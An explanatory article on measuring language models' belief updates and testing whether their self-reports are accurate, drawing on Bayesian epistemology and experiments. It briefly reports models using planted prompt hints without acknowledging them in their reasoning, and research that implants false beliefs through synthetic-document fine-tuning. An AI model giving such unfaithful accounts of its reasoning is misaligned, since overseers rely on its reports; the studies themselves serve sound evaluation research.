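# Whether AI models can report their own belief updates accurately without introspective access

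## What a belief update is and what it means to report one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Researchers use "beliefs" as shorthand for the view of the world that a model's answers and choices imply. These beliefs change when developers train the model further or when a user gives it new text. A user can then ask the model what it now believes and how much its beliefs have changed. The reply is a claim about the model itself, and it can be false. The model may have no way of observing its own change, which raises the question of how its report could still be accurate and how anyone could check it. Experiments on language models bear on this question, as does accuracy-first epistemology, a branch of philosophy that judges beliefs, and ways of revising them, by how close they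 come to the truth.

### Two ways a model's answers change

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the desired text more probable. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a simple case. A user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model must infer from these choices how the user weighs departure time, duration, stops and price. Before fine-tuning, the open model Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal reasoner's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. Fine-tuning on that reasoner's recommendations raised agreement to 84 per cent, and fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised it to 69 per cent. The training changed how the model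 learned from whatever it read afterwards more than it changed any single belief.

In-context learning changes a model's input but not its weights, so the change lasts only as long as the new text stays in the input. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's by 27.2 per cent on political issues after it had read texts from the opposing side. In-context learning and fine-tuning can have similar effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models fine-tuned to believe they were worthless stated their own needs less often than models that believed they were worthy. Behavioural effects of this kind also appeared without fine-tuning, in 14 of 16 combinations of task and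 model.

The routes differ, however, in what they leave available for reporting the change. Text in the context remains there for the model, or anyone else, to reread. A fine-tuned model has no copy of its old weights, and the training examples are not in its input. Even if they were, they would not be enough to establish what had changed. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model fine-tuned on another model's behaviour in one class of situations also behaved differently outside that class.

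### Credence, evidence and accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. For a language model, we have to specify how we obtained the number. A model's reported credence is the probability it states in words when asked. Its measured credence is estimated without a self-report, from sampled answers, token probabilities or choices.

An update is a change of credences in response to evidence. Philosophers also use the word for the standing strategy behind such changes, as Gallow (2018) does in *Updating for Externalists*; "update rule" is the clearer name for that. The best-known update rule is conditionalization. It requires the new credence in a hypothesis H, after learning E, to equal the old credence in H given E:

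new(H) = old(H | E) = old(H and E) / old(E)

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in H, the claim that a museum is closed today. The agent then learns E, that the museum's car park is empty. The probability of an empty car park is 0.8 if the museum is closed and 0.2 if it is open, so E is four times as likely if H is true. The agent's old credence in "closed and empty" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and its old credence in "open and empty" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its new credence in H is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

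The old credence in H does not determine the new one by itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, test language models against an exact standard, using a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts by treating all possible biases as equally likely, and who has seen k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and one who has seen twenty in forty are both at 0.5, but after one more head the first should be at 0.6 and the second at about 0.51.

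Accuracy is the closeness of credences to the truth. The Brier score measures it by squared error: count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, take the distance from the credence, and square it. Lower is better. A credence of 0.8 in H scores 0.04 if the museum is closed and 0.64 if it is open. An agent at 0.8 does not know which score it will get, but it can take the average, weighted by its own credences:

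0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If the same agent states 0.9, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. In general, an agent with credence p that states x has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest when x equals p. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, defines the expected accuracy of a set of credences as the average of its accuracy across the possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state. A scoring rule is strictly proper if every coherent set of credences (one that obeys the laws of probability) has a better expected score than any alternative when the expectation is calculated from those credences.

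Some plausible scores lack this property. If the penalty is the unsquared distance from the truth, an agent with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 from stating 0.8 and 0.20 from stating 1, so it has a reason to exaggerate if it wants to score well. A strictly proper rule removes that reason. Schoenfield points out that the theorem that defends conditionalization on grounds of accuracy also depends on such a rule.

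### Four questions about one report

Suppose a museum is closed, and a language model starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is. The model then reads in its context that the car park is empty. Researchers sample its answers many times and measure its new credence at 0.9. When asked about the change, the model replies that it went from 0.5 to 0.9. A second model gives the same two figures after seeing only the transcript, which includes the first model's earlier and later answers.

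The update was wrong, since conditionalization prescribes 0.8. The report is still faithful, because it matches the model's measured credence and the measured change. It is also close to the truth, but only by luck, with a Brier score of 0.01, better than the 0.04 that the correct credence would have received. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Over many days with an empty car park, the museum would be closed on 80 per cent of them, so a model that always said 0.9 would be overconfident. The correct figures are no evidence that the model knows how it changed, since a bystander could supply them from the transcript.

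If the model instead works through the arithmetic in its reply and reports 0.8, while its sampled answers stay at 0.9, its report matches the credence the evidence supports. Over many such days the report would be well calibrated, but it is not faithful. An evaluator who checked only calibration would pass this model and fail the earlier one, and checking only faithfulness would reverse those results.

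Such gaps occur in practice. Li and colleagues showed models a written record of 64 coin tosses and compared the probability each model gave to heads on the next toss with the estimate it stated when asked about the coin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-toss probability followed the proportion of heads in the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean it followed the proportion fully. The stated estimates of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama, followed the same record with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32.

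### Misfires

The model's move to 0.9 is a misfire, meaning an update that yields credences other than those the agent's rule prescribes for its evidence. An agent that stays at 0.5 because its rule is to ignore car parks has not misfired, because it followed its rule correctly, even if the rule is a bad one.

*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) describes an agent who glances at an unmarked clock face with one pointer that can stand in twelve positions. The agent can tell the pointer's position only to within one step. If the pointer is at 1, the agent's evidence is that it is at 12, 1 or 2, and the agent plans to conditionalize on exactly that. To carry out the plan, the agent has to guess where the pointer is, and is equally likely to guess 12, 1 or 2. Two times in three, the agent therefore conditionalizes on the wrong three positions and cannot tell that it has done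 so.

The same clock illustrates evidence externalism, the view that an agent's evidence can leave open what that evidence is. When the pointer is at 1, the agent's evidence doesn't rule out that it is at 2, where the agent would have had different evidence. Internalists deny that this can happen to a rational agent. Gallow sets out one reply on their behalf, that a rational agent also learns how its own credences have changed and can tell from this what the rest of its evidence was. This reply assumes that the agent can learn how its credences have changed, which is in doubt for a language model.

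A model has no declared rule for updating, so anyone who says that it misfired has to name the rule it failed to follow. No update misfires if the rule is whatever the network computes, but if the rule is conditionalization, every departure from it is a misfire, including departures regular enough to look like a different rule. For example, a record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts are the same evidence, but when Li and colleagues matched the two on the model's current estimate and then added the same 16 tosses, five of six models updated by different amounts depending on which format they had seen.

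### Introspective access

A system has introspective access if it can learn facts about its own states in a way that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching what they do. By contrast, a model doesn't need introspective access to report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. It can infer the setting from the text it has produced, but another model with the same prompt and text can do this too, and self-reflection doesn't improve accuracy.

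Researchers disagree about whether to call this sort of self-reading introspection. The lightweight definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) does not require privileged access, the special relation to one's own states that others lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires such access, which it defines as a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same or less computation. Binder and colleagues' test requires a model to correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and the same question, fails to report correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this test is too weak because it still admits facts that one could infer by reading the first model's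 outputs.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even privileged access is not enough to count as introspection. Every computation in a language model runs over hidden states, the numerical activations inside the network, so a report may depend on those states without the model representing them as its own. For judging a report of a belief update, though, privileged access is a more useful criterion than introspection, because it distinguishes a report that adds information to the transcript from one that anyone could have written by reading it.

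A model can have access to its present state without having access to how that state changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned to make risk-seeking decisions could describe that tendency when asked. Such a description doesn't cover what the model was like before fine-tuning. A model's account of its reasoning also doesn't reliably mention what influenced it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed, reports that models used hints researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

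### Modest and immodest

"Modest" and "immodest" apply to different things in different places. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis applies "immodest" to inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. A method is immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate, so a method that ties with a rival still qualifies. Whether a method is immodest depends on the class of rivals, the measure of accuracy and the available evidence. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) restates the definition more strictly. The method's estimate of its own accuracy must be higher than its estimate for any rival, and a method that fails this test is modest. Strictly proper scoring rules give credences a similar property, since an agent with a credence of 0.8 expects 0.8 to score better than any other figure.

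Lewis holds that nobody can stably trust a method that recommends a competitor over itself. But a method can easily be immodest, that is, recommend itself. Lewis recalls a crystal-gazer who asked her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes". Requiring immodesty can also favour absurd methods. Lewis considers a family of methods, due to Rudolf Carnap, that add λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible outcomes, to the real ones. For a coin that has landed heads k times in n tosses, the method with λ = 2 gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. After a single toss that lands heads, and with Carnap's squared-error measure of accuracy, the only immodest member of the family is λ = 0, which prescribes certainty that the next toss will also land heads, whereas λ = 2 prescribes a probability of two thirds.

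Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, defines modesty as the thesis that an ideally rational agent can be uncertain of its own rationality. In Carr's example, Jane has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and nobody can detect this by introspection. Her tea was harmless and her credence is rational, but she should now doubt that it is rational. Jane still knows that her credence is 0.5. Carr distinguishes her doubt from uncertainty about what one's credences are or how one updates, which raises separate problems. Jane can also be immodest in something like Lewis's sense, because 0.5 still has the best expected Brier score according to her own credence.

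Applied to accounts of update rules, "modest" and "immodest" mark a different contrast, which rests on Isaacs and Russell's distinction between following a rule and planning to follow it. An immodest account rates a rule by its results when an agent follows it perfectly, while a modest account rates it by its results when an agent tries to follow it and may fail. For example, one rule is to have credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. An agent that followed it perfectly would have a Brier score of 0 on whether the museum is open, and no rule could beat that. But an agent that sees only the empty car park has to guess. If it guesses that the museum is closed and adopts credence 1, its expected score is 0.20, compared with 0.16 if it had conditionalized. So the immodest account ranks the truth rule above conditionalization, and the modest account ranks it below.

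## Measuring how a model's beliefs have changed

Suppose a model reports that its credence went from 0.5 to 0.9. To check this, researchers need to measure its credence before and after the new text or training, independently of the report. They have four main ways to do this, which can give very different estimates of how large the same change was.

### Four methods

A researcher can measure a credence by repeated sampling, which means asking the same question in many fresh conversations and counting the answers. If the model answers "closed" 90 times in 100, its measured credence that the museum is closed is 0.9. Sampling needs no access to the model's internals, and it lets the model reason before it answers. But it takes many queries, and the result depends on the temperature. At a low setting, a model that only slightly favours "closed" will give that answer nearly every time. *On the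 attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that sampling may be reliable under certain conditions, but that no clear mechanism guarantees that the spread of a model's answers reflects its credences.

Token probabilities can replace repeated sampling. When the answer is a single word, one query gives the probability that repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would approach. This requires the developer to expose the probabilities, and reading them from the first word leaves the model no room to reason. *On the attribution of confidence* also points out that the probabilities apply to strings of text rather than propositions, so "closed" and "shut" split the probability even when they make the same claim. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used token probabilities in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* to track six models under persuasion. After each persuasive message,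 they asked the question again in a separate yes-or-no prompt and read the probability of the first token. They didn't rely on the model's reply to the persuader, because a model can reject an argument in words while its answer to the question changes.

Probability ratings are easy to collect, and they show changes too small to flip a yes-or-no answer. But a rating is a reported credence, so it can't independently check what the model says it now believes. Researchers can still use ratings to help check a model's claim about how its belief changed, if they collect the earlier and later ratings in conversations that aren't in the model's context when it makes the claim. Ratings also vary from one query to the next. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) asked models repeatedly for the probability of future events and found that the variance was highest for events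 with middling average ratings and lowest for those with averages near 0 or 1.

Tool choices come closest to what a model would do in use. A researcher gives the model a task and several tools, each implying a stance, and records which one it picks. But the choice depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs. With people, economists separate the two by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that this fails for a language model because it can't receive the payment and might not care about it.

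Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four graded attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones. But the attribute a language model named as most important was the one with the most weight in the statistical model only 61 per cent of the time.

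*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* applied three kinds of question to the same debates, which covered 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas with three runs each. Its figure of 54.7 per cent for GPT-5 is for answers to a choice between two opposed statements. The other questions gave different results:

| Model | Shift in stated choice (%) | Movement on a 0–100 rating (points) | Shift in actions and tool choices (%) |
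|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 19.1 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 13.4 | 17.8 |

Claude 4 Sonnet appears less than half as changeable as GPT-5 in its stated choices, but equally changeable in its actions. In the reading experiments, which used 51 political survey questions and texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4's stated choices shifted by 27.2 per cent and its actions by 23.3 per cent. When Grok 4 did its own web research instead, the shifts were 10.8 and 24.7 per cent. To check a model's report of how far it had moved against these results, we would first have to decide whether the report was about stated choices or actions.

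### When a measurement deserves the name of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a measurement can meet to varying degrees. Their conditions are for internal representations, which researchers read with a probe, a small separate model that uses a language model's activations to predict whether a sentence is true. The conditions are also a sensible test for measurements of behaviour.

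- **Accuracy:** on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the measured beliefs are mostly true, or the measured credences score well under a strictly proper scoring rule.
- **Coherence:** the measured credences obey the laws of probability, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to compound sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
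- **Use:** the representation guides what the model outputs.

No single condition is enough to show that a probe measures a model's beliefs. Some earlier probes were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but the sentences they were tested on contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence would be roughly coherent.

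If developers train a model to believe something false, a method that measures this belief correctly will return a false answer, so factual accuracy is a poor test of the method in that case. A sensible approach is to test the method on settled facts that the training did not target before applying it to the belief in question.

Coherence is easier to test because the test doesn't require knowing whether the claims are true. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a more specific version of a claim should never be more probable than the general one. Freedman and Toni (2025) found in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* that leading models of the time frequently broke such rules, even with techniques meant to improve their estimates of uncertainty. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025)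 describes systematic deviations of the same kind in GPT-4.

When a model's probabilities are incoherent, the size of a change in belief is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "the museum is closed" and 0.6 to "the museum is open", and after reading about the car park gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Its credence that the museum is closed has risen by 0.3 if measured directly, but by 0.4 if inferred from its credence that the museum is open. A report of either figure could count as faithful.

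### Whether updates follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to test using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should multiply the claim's odds by four, whatever the odds were before.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to compare the update a model makes with the update Bayes' rule requires. In one item, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". Separate runs of the model gave the probability of each name with and without the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each name. The model's update is the change in the log odds between the two names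 when the evidence is added. Under Bayes' rule, this should equal the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the evidence given each name.

Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between required and actual updates ranged from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it generally rose with model size. Correlation does not measure whether the updates are large enough. Among ten models from five families, the slope of actual on required updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be exact. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a slope of 0.46, so evidence that should multiply the odds by four would multiply them by about 1.9, raising a credence of 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.8. In roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the update went in the wrong direction.

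This test measures consistency, because the likelihoods are the model's own, so a model with absurd views about novelists could pass it. Some of the shortfall may also come from the method, since the slope was lower when the evidence was an improbable piece of text. The models had only been through pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, so the result may not carry over to the much larger chat models of 2026. *BASIL* (2025) tests reported credences by prompting models for their probability estimates and comparing those with Bayes' rule. The two kinds of test can give different results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, models' internal updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the updates they put into words, and that updating got worse as the games went on.

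Twenty Questions, in which a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret, allows a reading after every turn. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) adds a short prompt, "Is the secret", to the conversation so far and reads the probability b that the model gives to the true answer. The change at turn t is

log(b at turn t) − log(b at turn t − 1)

A rise in the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.04 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.4, because both are fourfold. Using this measure, *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* found that Qwen3 models struggled to update even when the quality of the questions was held constant, and that fine-tuning taught models to update coherently. The method is quick, but the researcher has to know the correct answer, and the measure doesn't show which wrong answers lost or gained probability.

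Conditionalization also implies that the order of the evidence does not affect the final credence. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested this by showing language models points on an unknown curve and asking them to predict the rest. They revealed the same points with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating curves, reached the same final state each time, but the language models could end up with different predictions. The models' confidence also fell partway through and then recovered, and starting with the least informative points delayed the fall. Working out a model's final credence may therefore require knowing both what it read and in what order.

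Some shifts may not be responses to evidence. *Accumulating Context* removed the sentences most relevant to each survey topic from conservative texts before giving them to the models. Grok 4 shifted on 90 per cent of topics with the full text and on 83 to 90 per cent with up to 200 sentences removed. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent with 200 sentences removed. The test used only three texts and ten topics, so small differences mean little. Still, Grok 4's result suggests that the general slant of a long text, rather than any particular argument in it, can change a model's answers.

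### How deeply fine-tuned beliefs are held

A model may repeat a claim from its training without relying on it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a model believes a claim by testing whether it applies the claim to related tasks, whether the belief survives challenge, and whether the claim's internal representation resembles that of a true statement. They taught Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, 24 in all. One version of the model, for example, learned that bakers typically bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. To see whether it applied this claim, they had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the claim, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against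 the claim over four turns.

Fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents that treated the claim as true usually produced beliefs that passed these tests. Putting the claim in the prompt had about as much effect on how the model did related tasks, but the model often dropped the belief when challenged. Even fine-tuning failed for some claims because they were too implausible. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Such a model may have no single credence to report.

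Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine fine-tuning with prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would believe whatever appeared there. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't name the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the proportion of responses showing belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. The beliefs were still weaker under push-back than beliefs from fine-tuning on a single fact.

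Further training then rewarded the model for not naming the prompt, and the rate rose again on some tests. By then the researchers were training the model on the behaviour they used to measure belief, which they acknowledge makes the measure harder to trust. They also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a network's activations into words. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when the original model read a false fact, but hardly at all in the trained models. The lens results are better evidence than the responses because the reward didn't depend on them.

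*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* examines beliefs that concern the model itself. For each of six beliefs, the training data was about 343 short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who felt worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The researchers then gave ten models a questionnaire in which each item offered six replies, one for each belief, and took the reply with the highest average token probability as the model's choice. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the rate was 16.7 per cent. The study also provides evidence on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. The researchers added one direction to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned,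 and the largest shifts this produced were 30 to 60 per cent of those from training.

### One measurement, worked through

Take the museum again. In 50 fresh conversations without the sentence about the empty car park, a model answers "closed" 25 times. In 50 conversations with the sentence, it answers "closed" 45 times, so its measured credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The standard error of this change of 0.4 is

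√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.08

A 95 per cent interval reaches about two standard errors either way, from 0.24 to 0.56. The credence has clearly risen.

Whether the update misfired is a harder question. The odds went from 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule allows only a factor of 4. The standard error of the logarithm of that factor is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

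√(1/25 + 1/25 + 1/45 + 1/5) ≈ 0.55

Converted back to odds, the interval for the factor runs from about 3 to 26. It includes 4, so 50 answers on each side aren't enough to distinguish this incorrect update from a correct one. With 400 answers on each side and the same proportions, the interval runs from about 6 to 13. This excludes 4, so a correct update looks unlikely.

That conclusion needs a control. Suppose the researcher runs another 400 conversations with a sentence of similar length that is irrelevant to opening hours, such as "The car park is east of the building", and the model answers "closed" 256 times. Merely mentioning a car park has raised the credence to 0.64. Compared with this control, saying that the car park was empty multiplied the odds by about 5, with an interval from 3.4 to 7.4. Because this interval includes 4, a factor of 4 is plausible again and there is no longer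 evidence of a misfire.

Measuring how fine-tuning changes a belief requires a control model fine-tuned on replies that don't express that belief. In the study of first-person reactions, three models trained on emotionally neutral replies chose "worthy" 14 to 24 points more often than before, though nothing in those replies expressed that belief. Models trained on "worthy" replies chose it only 5 to 17 points more often than these controls. If the study had compared them only with the untrained model, the whole rise would have appeared to come from the belief training.

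Noise can also look like a change in belief when a researcher asks each question only once before and once after. A model that answers "closed" with a probability of 0.9 both times will switch answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases. At 0.84 the rate is 27 per cent, about the size of Grok 4's shift after reading. Noise probably does not explain most of that shift, because across the models in-depth reading moved stated choices towards the politics of the text, and random switching would not consistently favour that direction. But the headline percentages in *Accumulating Context* do not subtract the switches expected from noise alone.

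If the wording of the question changes between the two readings, taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Lei and Cooper kept the data fixed and added a warning that the points didn't determine a unique curve. When they asked for each value separately, this warning shifted the predictions substantially, while an unrelated warning had little effect. Asking for all the values in one list also gave different predictions from asking for them one by one. In the questionnaire about the self, six of the ten models changed their most frequently chosen belief when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) changed, even before any fine-tuning. Both readings therefore need the same wording, and repeating the pair with several wordings shows how much the result depends on the wording.

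Measuring a model's belief can change that belief. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence during a persuasive conversation made them give up correct answers sooner. The researchers kept their own yes-or-no checks out of the conversation history so that the model never saw earlier checks when answering a new one.

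## Comparing the model's report with the measured change

Researchers who can measure a change in a model's credence can also ask the model for a forecast of the change ("Would this text change your answer?") or a retrospective report on it ("How did this training change you?"). Both describe a difference between two states of the model. *Position* (2026), which classifies models' statements about themselves, separates such counterfactual statements from statements of a general property, such as "I am honest".

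### Asking in a fresh conversation

The model should report its change in belief in a new conversation that doesn't contain its earlier answers. Otherwise, it could calculate the change by subtracting one answer from another. Seeing earlier answers can also alter the belief being measured. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that when models could see their own first answer, they became more confident in it without learning anything new, and were less likely to change it when given contrary advice.

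The contents of the new conversation should depend on the kind of update. For a forecast, the researcher shows the model two versions of a prompt, with and without the new text, and asks whether its answers would differ and by how much. For a retrospective report on a text, the researcher keeps the text and removes the model's earlier answers. After fine-tuning, the researcher has nothing to show the model, because the change is in the weights.

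A fresh conversation can miss a belief that a model formed while reasoning, because that belief may exist only in the original conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) let two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason partway through a case and then sampled several replies from that point, some of them probabilities and others decisions. The probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same stretch of reasoning than when they followed different stretches about the same case. To ask about a change that happened during reasoning, a researcher can copy the conversation up to that point and ask in the copy. But the model may then give an accurate report just by repeating what the transcript shows.

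Researchers also have to ask the model about the change itself, since its present credence doesn't determine how it would update. In coin experiments, Li and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied only the evidence, which was 8, 16 or 32 further tosses in several orders, usually with a quarter or three quarters of them heads. Researchers could score a model's forecasts of its updates against such measurements.

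### Scoring five reports

Suppose a model reads a town newsletter. Researchers measure its credence in five propositions with and without the newsletter, using 400 answers each time. They also ask the model, in fresh conversations, how much the newsletter changes each credence. The baseline in the last column predicts the average measured change, +0.18, for every proposition.

| Proposition | Credence before and after | Measured change | Reported change | Error of report | Error of baseline |
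|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed today | 0.50, 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| The ferry is running late | 0.30, 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| The library has a new roof | 0.40, 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The market will move to Sunday | 0.20, 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The mayor will stand again | 0.70, 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Mean | | +0.18 | +0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

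The model reports the right direction for four of the five propositions, with a mean error of 0.16. The constant baseline also gets four directions right, and its mean error is slightly smaller.

Yet the model's reports, unlike a constant, indicate which credences rose most. The correlation between reported and measured changes is 0.93. The reports are too low by 0.14 on average, and adding 0.14 to each would cut the mean error to 0.08, about half the baseline's. A researcher would have to estimate that correction on other propositions, because one fitted to these five will look better than it is.

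Noise matters most for the small changes. With 400 answers on each side, a change of 0.10 is about three standard errors from zero. With 50 answers on each side, it is just over one standard error from zero, which is too little to establish the direction of the last two changes.

### Preferences learned in fine-tuning

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could accurately report something they had learned in training and could not have guessed. The researchers set up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They then fine-tuned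 GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues tested what the models had learned by having each one make 50 new choices per character, every choice in a separate conversation. They then estimated the weights each model was using with logistic regression, which finds the weights that best explain a set of either-or choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

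The researchers then opened ten more conversations per character. In each, they asked the model to consider a decision and state how heavily it was weighting each attribute, but not which option it would choose. The averaged reports correlated with the measured weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, without the fine-tuning, answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

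A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the measured weights. Like any correlation, it does not show whether the reported values are on the right scale. Because the new weights were random, describing them accurately is close to describing what the training instilled, but nobody asked the models what their weights had been before training or how much those weights had changed.

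Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights. They fine-tuned the models on the intended weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below 0.80, the highest that the researchers know of for people describing their own weights. The models had actually ended up with weights slightly different from the intended ones, plausibly because some common-sense preferences, such as for larger condos, had survived the first round of training. The researchers trained on the intended weights so that the models would not improve merely by learning to report those preferences.

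The training also helped with 100 new characters whose choices had not appeared in the first round of fine-tuning. For instance, a model asked which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer had to rely on what it already assumed about him. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. These results are harder to interpret because the weights were no longer random, so a model could report some of them correctly from a general idea of what people like.

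Both models date from mid-2024, several generations ago, so the correlations are a poor guide to how well current models would do. A replication on newer models would need to keep the random weights, because they rule out guessing. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected.

### Forecasting a changed answer

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In the two tasks closest to forecasting an update, the model sees a prompt with and without some added text. It predicts whether its answer would change in one task, and how likely a change is in the other. The researchers run the model on both versions to find the true outcome.

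A model whose answers change in only 5 per cent of cases can be right 95 per cent of the time by always reporting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract from the model's score that of a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common outcome or, for numerical questions, the average one. The difference is the model's skill, which ranges from −1 to 1. For numerical answers, the score before subtraction is 1 minus the squared error. By that rule, the five newsletter reports and the dummy's constant prediction of +0.18 would both score 0.970, so the model's skill would be zero despite the correlation of 0.93.

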